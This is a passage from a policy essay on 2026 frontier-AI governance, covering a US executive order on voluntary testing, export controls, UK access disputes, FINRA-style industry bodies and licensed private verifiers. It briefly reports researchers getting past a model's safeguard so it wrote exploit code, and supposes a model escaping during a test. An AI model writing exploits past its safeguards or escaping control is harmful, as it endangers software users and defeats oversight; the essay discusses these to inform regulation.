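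On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that built a wider arrangement around this work. The order opens by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation" and imposes no new mandatory rules on developers. It gave agencies until 1 August to design a voluntary framework. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026) describes how the framework should work. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may ask whether a model in development qualifies, and may then give the government access to it for up to 30 days.

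The 30-day period ends when the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", not when it releases the model to the public, as some news reports said. The developer and the government may choose these partners together, and the partners are meant to strengthen critical infrastructure. Suppose Marlow's new model is very good at finding flaws in software. The government might examine it in May, and an electricity company might use it in June to repair its own control systems. Marlow would then sell the model to everyone in July, when attackers would find fewer flaws to exploit. The framework must also protect the developer's intellectual property and limit what officials may disclose.

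The administration was nervous about even this. Trump was due to sign a draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns (BGR, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*, 2026). The White House had already invited leading AI executives (Lennett, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, 2026). The draft would have had companies share models between 14 and 90 days before release. Pompilio, in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (2026), found the signed text otherwise nearly identical to a leaked draft, so the shorter review seems to have been the main concession. BGR, a lobbying firm, considers the result a workable starting point.

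If a test under this framework finds something alarming, the order gives officials no new power to delay the release, so they have to persuade the company or use powers they already have.

### The Claude Fable 5 episode

The Commerce Department used one of those existing powers later the same month, when Secretary Howard Lutnick put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls days after their launch, according to TechCentral. Amazon researchers had got past one of Fable 5's safeguards. By Anthropic's account, they just asked the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It identified vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code to exploit them.

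Programmers make similar requests every day for good reasons, so the severity was hard to judge. Anthropic disputed it by showing that less capable rival models could do the same. It still had to disable both models worldwide overnight. The government had barred it from releasing them to any foreign national, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Americans lost access too, probably because an online service cannot easily check every user's citizenship. Anthropic restored the models two weeks later, after a negotiation that it said had no rules, protocol or playbook.

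Export control is a formal legal power, but informal bargaining determined what Anthropic had to do to get its models back. The June order's framework was not due until August, so the two sides had no agreed way to decide how serious a flaw must be to warrant action, whether it matters that rival models have the same flaw, how long the company gets for repairs, or who decides that the repairs are good enough. The standards body that Google DeepMind's Hassabis proposed in July would test models against a published protocol before release and manage repairs afterwards. For supporters of government testing, the episode is a strong argument for settling such procedures early.

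Even with a protocol, the government would still have export controls. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warned that the order had become "a standing policy tool" that officials could use against any inconvenient company. This power also complicates CAISI's position, because CAISI asks labs to share their models voluntarily but belongs to the Commerce Department, which shut two of them down. A lab might cooperate more readily to stay on good terms with the department, or it might hide weaknesses that could bring another order. UK AISI has less of this problem because it has no comparable power behind it.

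### Singapore, China and South Korea

Several Asian governments have gone beyond testing and given industry bodies money or official standing.

| | AI Verify Foundation (Singapore) | AI Industry Alliance (China) | AI Safety Consortium (South Korea) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founder | Infocomm Media Development Authority, a state agency, in 2023 | Companies and institutes under the guidance of four central government bodies, in 2017 | The state's AI Safety Institute, in 2024 |
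| Who pays | Mainly the state agency, which owns the foundation | A state research academy provides the secretariat | The state funds the institute that runs it |
| Members | Google, IBM, Microsoft and many smaller companies | Hundreds of companies, universities and institutes | 24 founding members, including Naver, Kakao and LG AI Research |
| Main output | Free testing software and trials of AI products | Technical standards, tests and the safety commitments of December 2024 | Joint research on risks and testing |

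Singapore's foundation has produced the most practical tools. Its first software package checked ordinary AI systems for problems such as unfair treatment of different groups, and a later one, Project Moonshot, tests language models. In 2025 it paired 16 specialist testing companies with 17 organisations that were using generative AI, so that users such as hospitals and banks could learn how to check a product in their own setting. This work helps the customers of frontier developers, but there is little sign that it has changed how Google or Microsoft trains its largest models, or when either releases them.

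China's alliance aimed more directly at developers. In December 2024, 17 companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent, signed its safety commitments. They promised to set up safety teams, try to break their own models before release, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about their models and support research on frontier risks. The commitments did not require them to name a level of danger at which they would stop. Chinese law already required companies to assess public chatbots for security and register them with the authorities, so it is hard to tell whether a signatory ran a given test because of its promise or the law. No signatory appears to have publicly delayed a frontier model because of the commitments.

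In South Korea, the clearest change came before the consortium existed. In May 2024, sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish policies for managing severe risks, and four more joined later. The Korean company Naver published its policy the following month, with checks every three months for the risk of losing control of a model. By December 2025, twelve companies had published policies, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). They included Naver but not the three Chinese companies that had made the same promise (Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI). A specific request at an international summit seems to have had more effect on Naver than membership of a national body. South Korea has since put some safety duties into law, in an act that took effect in January 2026.

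The three governments easily attracted members, and Singapore in particular got useful tools from its funding. The evidence that government backing changed frontier development is weak. Singapore and South Korea are also poorly placed to influence the largest labs, which are American and Chinese.

### When the tester loses access

Critics of this approach object that companies can withdraw the permission that testers depend on. Nguyen and colleagues point out that companies now grant access at their own discretion, one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements. A lab could give testers access for years and then refuse it for the one model that worries its own staff. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, adds that under voluntary compliance "the outcome is only a suggestion, not a standard".

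UK AISI's access to frontier models proved fragile in September 2026, when Anthropic did not give it Mythos 5.1. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for testing. On 24 September it emerged that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep their newest models from the institute until American officials had reviewed them. An official said this was policy "because they're American companies", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that it still had early access to some of the most capable models and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release.

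The institute regained at least part of its access within three weeks. On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that it was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, though he did not list them all. He was cautious about how long this would last, saying that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

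Supporters of voluntary testing can reply that the labs had cooperated for years and that the interruption came from another government. Labs get free work from specialists, and a good result from an independent tester is worth more to customers than a lab's own assurance. A lab that refuses also attracts attention, as Anthropic did when de Zoete's letter became public. These incentives are weakest for a lab that expects a bad result.

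Nguyen and colleagues suggest a stronger remedy, in which labs sign multi-year agreements that combine money for testing with access to models, including those used only internally, so that a lab could not quietly withdraw either one. A legislature could go further and require labs to admit testers while still leaving the standards to industry. This would be a small step towards co-regulation, and Britain is already taking a similar one. Ministers plan to amend a cybersecurity bill to cover the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*.

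A legal right of access would suit the United States better than Britain. Congress could require American labs to give CAISI access, although CAISI would need far more than $10 million a year to use that access well. Parliament could make early testing a condition of selling a model in Britain. But if the US government told a lab not to share the model, the lab would probably obey, and British customers would have to wait.

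## The case for an industry body supervised by a federal agency

A supervised self-regulatory organization (SRO) would have the guaranteed access that voluntary testers lack, because every frontier developer would have to join and admit its examiners. Most of the 2026 AI proposals copy FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which regulates American stockbrokers under federal supervision.

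### How FINRA works

Congress set up the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in 1934 to police stock trading. The exchanges already had rules for their members, but thousands of brokers traded elsewhere, and the SEC had too few staff to inspect them all. The Maloney Act of 1938 allowed these brokers to form associations to write and enforce rules under the SEC's supervision. The main one, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), merged with the New York Stock Exchange's member-regulation arm in 2007 and became FINRA.

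Brokers could at first stay out of NASD, but the Act gave them a commercial reason to join by letting NASD forbid its members to offer outsiders the discounts they gave each other. Congress did not generally require membership until 1983, as Joseph Hoefer of the firm Monument Advocacy notes in the Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026). Today almost any firm that sells securities to the American public has to belong, so a broker that FINRA expels is usually out of business.

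FINRA has about 3,200 member firms, around 4,000 staff and a budget that Thomas puts at $1.3 billion, nearly all of it from fees on the industry. Its fines have mostly totaled $50 million to $100 million a year. Critics complain that a body that spends the fines it collects has a motive to impose them. FINRA keeps fine money separate from its operating budget and restricts how that money can be used, according to a FINRA board report (2026).

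The board has between 22 and 25 members, according to FINRA's *Election Notice* (2026). One is the chief executive, ten come from industry, and the rest are public governors, who cannot have a material business relationship with a member firm. In July 2026 there were 12 public governors and 10 from industry. Member firms elect seven of the industry governors, and each firm votes only for candidates from its own size class, so the largest brokerages can't win all seven seats.

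FINRA's staff draft a new rule and consult committees of members. The board votes on the draft, and FINRA files it with the SEC, which publishes it for public comment. The SEC then has 45 days, or 90 if it needs them, to approve the rule, reject it or open a longer inquiry, which must end within 240 days of publication. For example, FINRA filed an amendment to its rules on underwriters' terms on 22 January 2026, and a release on it from the SEC (2026) is dated 23 April.

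Minor changes take effect immediately. For example, a fee change that FINRA filed on 28 April came into force as soon as the SEC received it. The SEC has 60 days to suspend such a change.

Penalties can also go through several stages of review. Suppose FINRA's examiners find that a broker hid charges from its customers. Most firms settle. If the broker contests the finding, a hearing panel can fine, suspend or expel it. The broker can then appeal to a council within FINRA, to the SEC, and finally to a federal court. FINRA used to be able to expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the case, but a federal appeals court objected in 2024 and FINRA changed its rules.

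### FINRA's record

NASD's best-known failure concerned prices on the Nasdaq market, which it owned. Dealers quoted shares in eighths of a dollar, but in 1994 two economists noticed that for many large stocks almost nobody used the odd eighths (⅛, ⅜, ⅝ and ⅞). If every dealer avoids them, the gap between the buying and selling price can't fall below 25 cents, whereas competition might have narrowed it to 12.5 cents. That difference would cost a customer who bought and later sold 1,000 shares $125.

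In 1996 the SEC found that NASD had failed to investigate properly and that dealers had too much influence over how it regulated them. The SEC made NASD accept 14 undertakings, including one to add more public and independent governors. The SEC corrected the problem, but only after outsiders had found it in publicly available price data.

FINRA now wants to undo part of that settlement. On 2 November 2026 it asked the SEC to let industry governors outnumber public ones by one or two seats, according to Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026). It argues that NASD's sale of Nasdaq in 2006 removed the old conflict of interest and that a board with more industry experience would work better. The audit committee would keep its public majority. The request weakens the argument that AI could borrow FINRA's public majority as a safeguard, because the same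 pressure would probably arise sooner in a body with a dozen powerful members.

FINRA's critics also think it punishes too lightly. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Brad Bennett, who once ran FINRA's enforcement, has said some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine of several million dollars than to comply. In 2021, FINRA imposed its largest fine until then, $57 million, on the trading app Robinhood. That was about 3% of the company's revenue that year. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted" but did not use it in the first year. Consultants at SLCG, who advise law firms in securities disputes, counted at least 13 firms they thought deserved the label.

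Bernard Madoff ran the largest known Ponzi scheme while his brokerage was a member of NASD and then FINRA. The SEC also missed the fraud despite detailed warnings, so the case counts against the supervisor as much as against the SRO. Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, argues in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (2026) that SROs can play a narrow role but can't replace public oversight. Thomas replies that the SEC has repeatedly compared the model with alternatives and kept it. But the SEC has its own interest in keeping the model, since without FINRA it would have to find the money to inspect 3,200 firms itself.

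### The proposals of 2026

Thomas proposed a FINRA for AI in April. His first version would have recognised the Frontier Model Forum as the industry body and given every member firm a board seat. Google named the idea the frontier AI regulatory organisation, or "FARO", in *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026), published on 25 June. Hassabis made his own proposal in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* on 14 July. Three days later, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan inside the government. Thomas published a more detailed design on 30 July.

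| | Who takes part | Check before release | Board | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Developers of frontier models | The lab vouches for its own compliance; auditors review its procedures once a year | Independent and industry directors, in unstated proportions | Commerce, Treasury, Energy or another agency |
| Hassabis | Labs whose models reach set benchmark scores; voluntary at first | The body tests for up to 30 days; later, a model must pass | Mostly independent, with technical experts and open-source representatives | Federal, agency not named |
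| Bessent's plan | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | SEC |
| Thomas (July) | Any developer above a threshold of computing power | The body tests, and a model must pass | Independent majority of two or three | A new Commerce Department agency built from CAISI |

Google's version would demand the least at first. Each lab would publish its own safety framework, and an outside auditor would check once a year whether the lab had followed it. The auditor would see a fixed set of documents, the lab could fix problems before the report became final, and the report would go confidentially to the FARO. So if Marlow committed to two weak tests in its framework and ran both, it would pass. Audits against common standards would come later, once the FARO had adopted some. Google's list of precedents is also broad, since it includes the American Medical Association, which doctors need not join and which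 licenses nobody.

Google hopes that foreign governments will accept a FARO's approval in place of their own testing. Nguyen and colleagues doubt that allies would trust an American body funded by American labs, and they recommend reserving seats for allied governments from the start.

Hassabis would have the body run tests itself from the beginning. It would revise them about every quarter and eventually write tests that the labs had never seen, so that nobody could train a model to pass them. He would also let the body coordinate a slowdown among the labs if the danger became serious enough. But in the voluntary stage, labs would share models "up to 30 days before release", so a lab that shared its model only three days before would technically comply. He told Axios in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* that he wanted the body running before the end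 of the year.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, praised the essay, and Altman and Musk approved more cautiously. Even David Sacks, who had helped to stop Trump's executive order in May, preferred the idea to direct regulation. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who now runs a safety non-profit, accepted the practical case for starting voluntarily but wanted a precise timetable for making the scheme compulsory. Hassabis had not given one. He wanted to wait until the tests had proved "effective and robust", but did not say who would decide whether they had.

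Under Bessent's plan, banks, which feared AI-assisted hacking, would have helped the labs set the standards, according to *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*, a Bloomberg report in Claims Journal. The body would have reported to the SEC. Thomas thinks the SEC is the wrong supervisor because it knows how to oversee an SRO but lacks the specialists and secure facilities to judge whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon.

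The White House drafted an executive order and circulated it internally, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*, but the draft had reportedly stalled by 28 August. Hess (2026) also noted the stall in *US still pinning down AI approach*. The administration had been divided for months. Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, had been unhappy about Sacks's intervention in May, according to Mint's *Inside the White House tussle to sway Trump on AI*. A month after the reports of the stall, Trump and the six companies signed the Accord, which has no supervising agency.

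### Thomas's design

Thomas gives more institutional detail than the companies or the government. He would require any organisation that maintains a model trained with at least 10²⁶ floating point operations (FLOPs), which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication, to join the industry body. Training a language model takes roughly six FLOPs per parameter for each token, or fragment of text, so a model with 1 trillion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens needs 6 × 10¹² × 1.7 × 10¹³, or just over 10²⁶. The FRONTIER Act uses the same threshold, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

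Computing power is easy to measure but only roughly indicates how dangerous a model is. A company can train a small model on a large model's answers, a method called distillation, and get much of the large model's ability with a fraction of the computing power. Thomas would therefore let the supervisor bring in a company that was plainly avoiding the threshold, and eventually replace the threshold with a test of what models can do. He gives this power to the supervisor because existing members could otherwise change the threshold to suit themselves.

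**The board.** Thomas would have members elect the industry governors, so that no company could count on a seat from which to push rules that hurt its rivals. He had earlier suggested one seat per firm. Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three, and terms would be staggered and longer than four years. Hassabis pictures winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, on the board. Thomas wants people who are good at asking hostile questions, more like activist investors than eminent academics.

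A new independent governor would need approval from both the independent and the industry governors. On a board with seven independent and five industry governors, a nominating committee with an independent majority would propose a candidate, who would need votes from at least four independents and three industry governors. The supervisor could still veto the winner. This should produce governors whom the labs respect, but it would also let three industry governors block anybody with a reputation for toughness. Thomas doesn't say what happens if the two sides keep rejecting each other's choices. An empty seat would reduce the independent majority, so industry governors might be happy to wait. One remedy would be to let the supervisor fill any seat left vacant for, say, six months.

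The members of a self-regulatory organization (SRO) might write one acceptable set of rules and then stop. Thomas would let the supervisor request a rule on a particular subject by a deadline, and write its own if the response was inadequate. This combines two existing powers. The federal energy regulator can order the electricity industry's SRO to propose a standard, and the SEC can change the rules of the bodies it supervises. Every rule the SRO proposed would also need the supervisor's approval.

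These powers leave the SRO open to the political interference that its private board was meant to prevent. Thomas argues that since the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will, so political independence has to come from the board. Only the board could remove a governor, but a president who disliked the board could still have the supervisor veto its candidates, reject its budget and rewrite its rules. Thomas would require public comment, written reasons and a right to go to court, which would slow such interference but not prevent it.

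**Inspection.** The SRO's examiners would audit how a lab selects its data, trains its models and monitors them after release. Models that a lab uses only internally would also need to pass safety tests. Each lab would name safety officers. The SRO might license them, so that an officer who refused to approve a dangerous model could take the licence to another employer. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a body with early access to every lab's models would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies, a danger that FINRA has never faced.

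Thomas would fund the body through a levy on the companies that supply computing power, which would pass the cost on to their customers. If Americans spend $200 billion a year on computing for AI, a levy of 0.1% would raise $200 million, enough for 100 engineers at Thomas's benchmark of $1 million each and another $100 million for tests. No lab could cut the body's funding by withholding dues. But Google supplies its own computing, while some of its rivals rent theirs. Unless the levy also covered Google's internal use, it would fall more heavily on those rivals.

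**Foreign and open-weight models.** Foreign labs would have to meet the SRO's standards in America but would have no vote. Cloud companies could offer a closed foreign model only after the SRO had certified the American version. The supervisor would test open-weight models at public expense and keep a register of those that passed. A company that used a registered model would have to declare that it had not retrained the model to weaken its safeguards. Hospitals and banks would probably comply, but a hacker who had downloaded the weights would not. Thomas concedes that his rules would control businesses better than individuals. Companies that deploy open-weight models would also have no part in the SRO, although Hassabis wants open-source representatives on the board.

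### How a dispute would run

Suppose Marlow finishes a model that is good at biology. A year earlier, the supervisor had asked the SRO for a rule on biological risk. Under that rule, any model that scores above 50 on a test of laboratory troubleshooting must pass further tests before release. Marlow's model scores 58, so the SRO's examiners, who work separately from the people who designed the test, run the further tests. In 4 of 20 attempts, they get the model to give useful help with a dangerous bacterium.

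Marlow objects that all of this help is in textbooks. Under Thomas's procedure, the two sides first try to settle. The examiners offer to approve the model if Marlow adds a filter for questions about dangerous organisms and passes a repeat test. Marlow refuses because the filter would also block questions from hospital researchers. The case goes to formal adjudication, and Marlow loses. It can appeal to the SRO's board, then to the supervisor and then to a federal court.

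In the earlier example, a six-week delay cost Marlow $60 million in lost business, or $10 million a week. If the appeals take 20 weeks, Marlow loses $200 million even if it wins, so it will probably accept the filter. This is the kind of result Thomas wants, since he expects formal cases to be rare. But Marlow would face the same pressure to accept it if the examiners were wrong.

The board might not judge Marlow's appeal fairly either. Its five industry governors may come from labs that gain customers while Marlow waits. If all five vote against Marlow, they need only two of the seven independents for a majority. Thomas sees rivalry as useful because members want the SRO to scrutinise their competitors, but that rivalry is also a good reason to keep them from deciding competitors' appeals. The statute could require industry governors to recuse themselves from those cases.

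If Marlow had released the model before the examiners raised the problem, delay would work in its favour, because it could keep selling the model during the appeals unless somebody suspended it. Thomas would leave suspensions and large fines to the supervisor and let the SRO impose lighter penalties, such as extra testing. His April version let the SRO suspend models itself. The change leaves the most urgent decision, whether to suspend a model, to a government agency, which would need to be able to make it quickly. The supervisor could also act against Marlow directly if the SRO's staff ignored the violation, and it could punish the SRO for neglect.

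### Does Congress treat SROs better than agencies?

Thomas accepts that an ordinary agency could do all this in theory. Congress could let it pay market salaries, fund it from the industry and free it from slow rulemaking procedures. But he argues that Congress has never given these features to a direct regulator, while it has repeatedly given them to SROs.

The funding argument for an industry body is overstated, because federal agencies can also collect fees from the companies they regulate. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which regulates national banks, is funded by fees from those banks and does not depend on an annual vote in Congress. Nuclear operators pay for most of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's budget, and drug companies for a large share of the Food and Drug Administration's, although Congress still votes on what those agencies can spend.

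Thomas's argument about pay is stronger. Congress has allowed the SEC and the bank regulators to pay more than the ordinary civil service, but their specialists still earn far less than the $1 million that he thinks a good AI engineer costs. Congress seems very unlikely to approve a regulator with a hundred officials on that salary.

The difference in speed between an industry body and an agency depends on the rule. An agency with good cause can skip public comment, and the Federal Aviation Administration can order urgent aircraft repairs within days. FINRA can make minor rule changes immediately, but harder ones take months. An industry body for AI could quickly replace a test that every model had learned to pass, which would matter if tests changed every quarter. A rule about which models may not be sold would probably take longer.

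The bigger difficulty is that Thomas's plan also needs a strong agency. The supervisor has to judge technical rules, rewrite bad ones, hear appeals and test open-weight models. He would build it from CAISI, which is small and has struggled to keep a director. Chris Fall resigned in July 2026 after about three months, according to Kahn, and the administration had already replaced its original choice, Colin Burns, because he once worked for Anthropic. An SRO could hire engineers the government can't afford, but then the supervisor would understand less than the people it supervised, and its approval might become a formality. Congress could spend part of the compute levy on the supervisor, but that wouldn't raise civil-service salaries.

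### What could start without a statute

Compulsory membership and binding penalties need an act of Congress. Thomas thinks the president could begin without one by using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements among competing companies and protect those companies from antitrust suits. The labs would form a "proto-SRO" and write guidelines for testing. CAISI would approve the guidelines, and federal departments would buy only from labs that followed them.

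Brokers had a reason to join NASD before the law required it, because NASD denied discounts to outsiders. Federal contracts could give labs that want government business a similar reason to join the proto-SRO. Thomas adds that early members would write norms that a later statute would probably keep. The proto-SRO would be a firmer start than the Accord, because CAISI would review its standards and a lab that ignored them would lose sales. But it could not fine anybody, and a lab with few government customers could leave.

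The political prospects for a statute are mixed. Under Thomas's bargain, industry would get one federal rulebook in place of many state laws, and safety advocates would get rules with penalties. Democrats will control Congress from January 2027 and want to regulate AI, but Trump has resisted anything that might slow the industry, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). The FRONTIER Act's sponsors are also rewriting it so that stronger state laws would survive, which would give the labs less reason to accept the bargain.

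Hoefer would start the body as a voluntary scheme and have Congress consider making it compulsory only once it had proved effective. Any compulsory version would expire after five years unless Congress renewed it, which would force lawmakers to ask whether it had improved safety or become a cartel. But an expiry date would also give a lab facing a large penalty a reason to stall and lobby against renewal.

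## The case for competing private verifiers licensed by government

A single industry body for AI would have no competitor, so if it wrote bad tests, every developer would have to run them until the body's supervisor stepped in. Some reformers would rather have government license several private bodies, each with its own methods, and let developers choose among them.

The best-known version comes from the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who call it a "regulatory market". The government sets the outcome it wants and licenses private regulators that seem able to deliver it. Every company has to hire one, but can choose which and can switch. The private regulators write the detailed rules, inspect their clients and penalise violations. Because the regulators compete on cost and efficiency, Hadfield and Clark expect them to invent better tools, including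 some that use AI.

Suppose a government wants safe self-driving cars and allows one serious accident per 10 million miles. One private regulator might require a particular sensor, while another might monitor the cars' data and take any fleet with too many near misses off the road. The government doesn't need to know which method is better, because it counts the accidents and withdraws the licence of any regulator whose clients exceed the limit.

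For the most serious risks from frontier AI, a government can't reliably judge verifiers by counting disasters, because disasters are rare. If a careless lab has a 2% chance of a disaster each year and a careful one has a 1% chance, the careless lab still has about a 90% chance of getting through five years without one, compared with 95% for the careful lab. A lenient verifier could therefore keep a clean record for years. The government would have to judge verifiers by their methods instead, which requires some of the expertise that the scheme was meant to make unnecessary.

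### Ball's voluntary version

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, the policy writer Dean Ball (2025) proposes a voluntary version of the scheme. A government commission would license private bodies for their technical ability and independence from industry. The commission might include the director of NIST, the president's science adviser and outside experts, and it would have no broad power to write rules. The private bodies would publish safety and security standards and audit each client once a year. They would examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally, because individual models now change almost weekly.

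A developer that joined would gain a safe harbour from tort claims (lawsuits over injury or loss) when customers misuse its models. If a fraudster used one of Marlow's models to empty people's bank accounts, the victims could sue the fraudster but not Marlow. They could still sue Marlow if the model escaped during a test and emptied the accounts itself. The safe harbour would not cover reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent developers, and it would not change consumer protection or civil rights law.

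Ball compares AI to the telephone network, since a swindler's victims can't sue the phone company for carrying his call. He also worries that a judge and jury with no knowledge of AI would otherwise set the first safety standards, in whichever case reached court first. The comparison is imperfect because a lab can train its model to refuse a swindler and can monitor for suspicious requests. Ball lists such monitoring among the safeguards a lab should have. Full protection from lawsuits would also leave many victims with nobody worth suing. Ball offers two softer versions. The safe harbour could cover harm only up to a certain level, such as $500 million in property damage, or courts could presume that a certified developer took reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise.

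The obvious weakness is that developers might choose the least demanding body. To discourage this, Ball would let the commission revoke the licence of any body that ignores its clients' failures. Every client of that body would then lose its protection, including those that did nothing wrong, so careful developers would avoid a body known to be lax.

Whether this works depends on the amounts at stake and the chance of revocation. Suppose a strict body's rules cost Marlow $50 million a year and a lenient body's cost $10 million, while the safe harbour is worth $120 million. Marlow saves $40 million by choosing the lenient body, but loses $120 million if that body loses its licence over another client's disaster. It should choose the lenient body unless it thinks the chance of revocation is above one in three. Marlow would also doubt that the commission would revoke the licence, since that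 would expose several large American companies to lawsuits at once. Ball doesn't say whether clients would keep their protection for harms that happened before the revocation. If they would, choosing the lenient body is even less risky.

### What California enacted

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. The better known, SB 813, was originally close to Ball's idea. Its sponsor was Fathom, the non-profit where Ball was a fellow, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). In the 2025 version, the attorney general would have designated private bodies for three-year terms, according to BillTrack50's *CA SB813*. A summary in LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* mentions a legal presumption that might have protected developers of certified models in court. A later version, which a California State Assembly committee analysed, would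 have set up a state AI commission and allowed audits against an "advanced safety standard".

The signed law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), omits the presumption, the commission and the advanced standard. It requires the state's Government Operations Agency to write criteria for designating independent verification organisations by 1 January 2028. An applicant must explain its methods and show that it has qualified staff and can manage conflicts of interest. The agency must also have procedures for suspending or removing a verifier for reasons such as misleading reports or poor cybersecurity.

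The office of Senator McNerney, the bill's author, calls the law the first of its kind in the nation and describes the framework as voluntary. No developer has to hire a verifier. The only legal benefit for a developer that does is a provision on lawsuits over harm from AI, which makes an audit performed to a standard identified under the law "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Marlow could show the jury its audit, and the jury could still decide that Marlow was careless. The victim's lawyers could also use the audit if it had found faults. Because the provision refers to the standard and not to the auditor's official status, an audit by a firm without that status might count just as much.

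Official recognition in California therefore gives a verifier a title and some credibility, but it gives developers little reason to pay for verification. It also gives them no benefit that the state could withdraw under Ball's collective punishment. The state says it does not endorse the models that verifiers examine.

The second law is stricter, but it covers auditors. From 2029, anyone who wants to sell or conduct an audit of the controls an AI system needs to comply with state law must first join a public register, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors may not check their own work or have a financial interest that would impair their independence. They also may not assign anyone who, within the past year, was materially responsible at the client for the subject of the audit. Each report must list what the auditor could not examine. Anyone can report misconduct, and the agency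 can remove an auditor from the register after giving it a chance to respond.

The legislature weakened one safeguard before passing the law. Earlier versions of the bill would have barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The signed law only bars individual auditors from seeking or accepting such a job during the audit, so an auditor could finish a generous report and apply to the client days later. Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's rules instead, which is an example of deemed status.

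Both laws let the audited company pay its auditor. SB 813 requires market rates and forbids fees that depend on the result. Marlow therefore can't offer $2 million for a pass and nothing for a fail, but it can still switch auditors the next year.

### The verifier provision of the FRONTIER Act

Congress is considering the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, would require "very large" frontier developers to retain a licensed verifier. The term covers developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years, so the requirement would probably apply to only a handful of companies. Smaller frontier developers that had spent at least $1 billion would need a yearly outside audit of whether they followed their own safety framework, but their auditor would not need a licence.

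A new under secretary in the Commerce Department would license the verifiers. Each applicant would propose its own tests and receive a license only if the under secretary found them adequate. King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, prefers this to writing technical standards into law because the tests could change with the technology.

Verifiers must check that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. Suppose a model would bring $10 billion in benefits and could cause a disaster costing $1 trillion. A verifier that puts the chance of disaster at 1 in 1,000 calculates an expected loss of $1 billion and passes the model. Another that puts it at 1 in 50 calculates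 a loss of $20 billion and fails it. Both could defend their estimates, and the developer would prefer to hire the first.

The bill has several protections against a verifier that is too friendly to the developer. The verifier must report at least every six months and send each report to the under secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't ask for changes to a finished report before the government sees it. The developer then has to publish a redacted version. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary, who can suspend the model. The under secretary can also order a fresh assessment at any time to check earlier findings.

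A verifier would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer ignored. This would give verifiers a good reason to document the problems they find. But the bill would also make them immune from nearly all lawsuits over disasters, except for deaths and serious injuries that they caused through wilful misconduct. Most of the pressure on them to be honest would therefore have to come from the under secretary's willingness to revoke licences. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on how many verifiers existed and how independent they were.

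Fathom (2026) welcomed the bill as a way to create a competitive market in verification. OpenAI supports its third-party audits but has not endorsed the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. If Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

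### What happened with credit ratings

Writers at the Cato Institute want separate private evaluators for cybersecurity, biology and other risks, but they admit that labs may look for the most lenient one. Bond issuers have shopped around in this way among credit rating agencies, which grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay.

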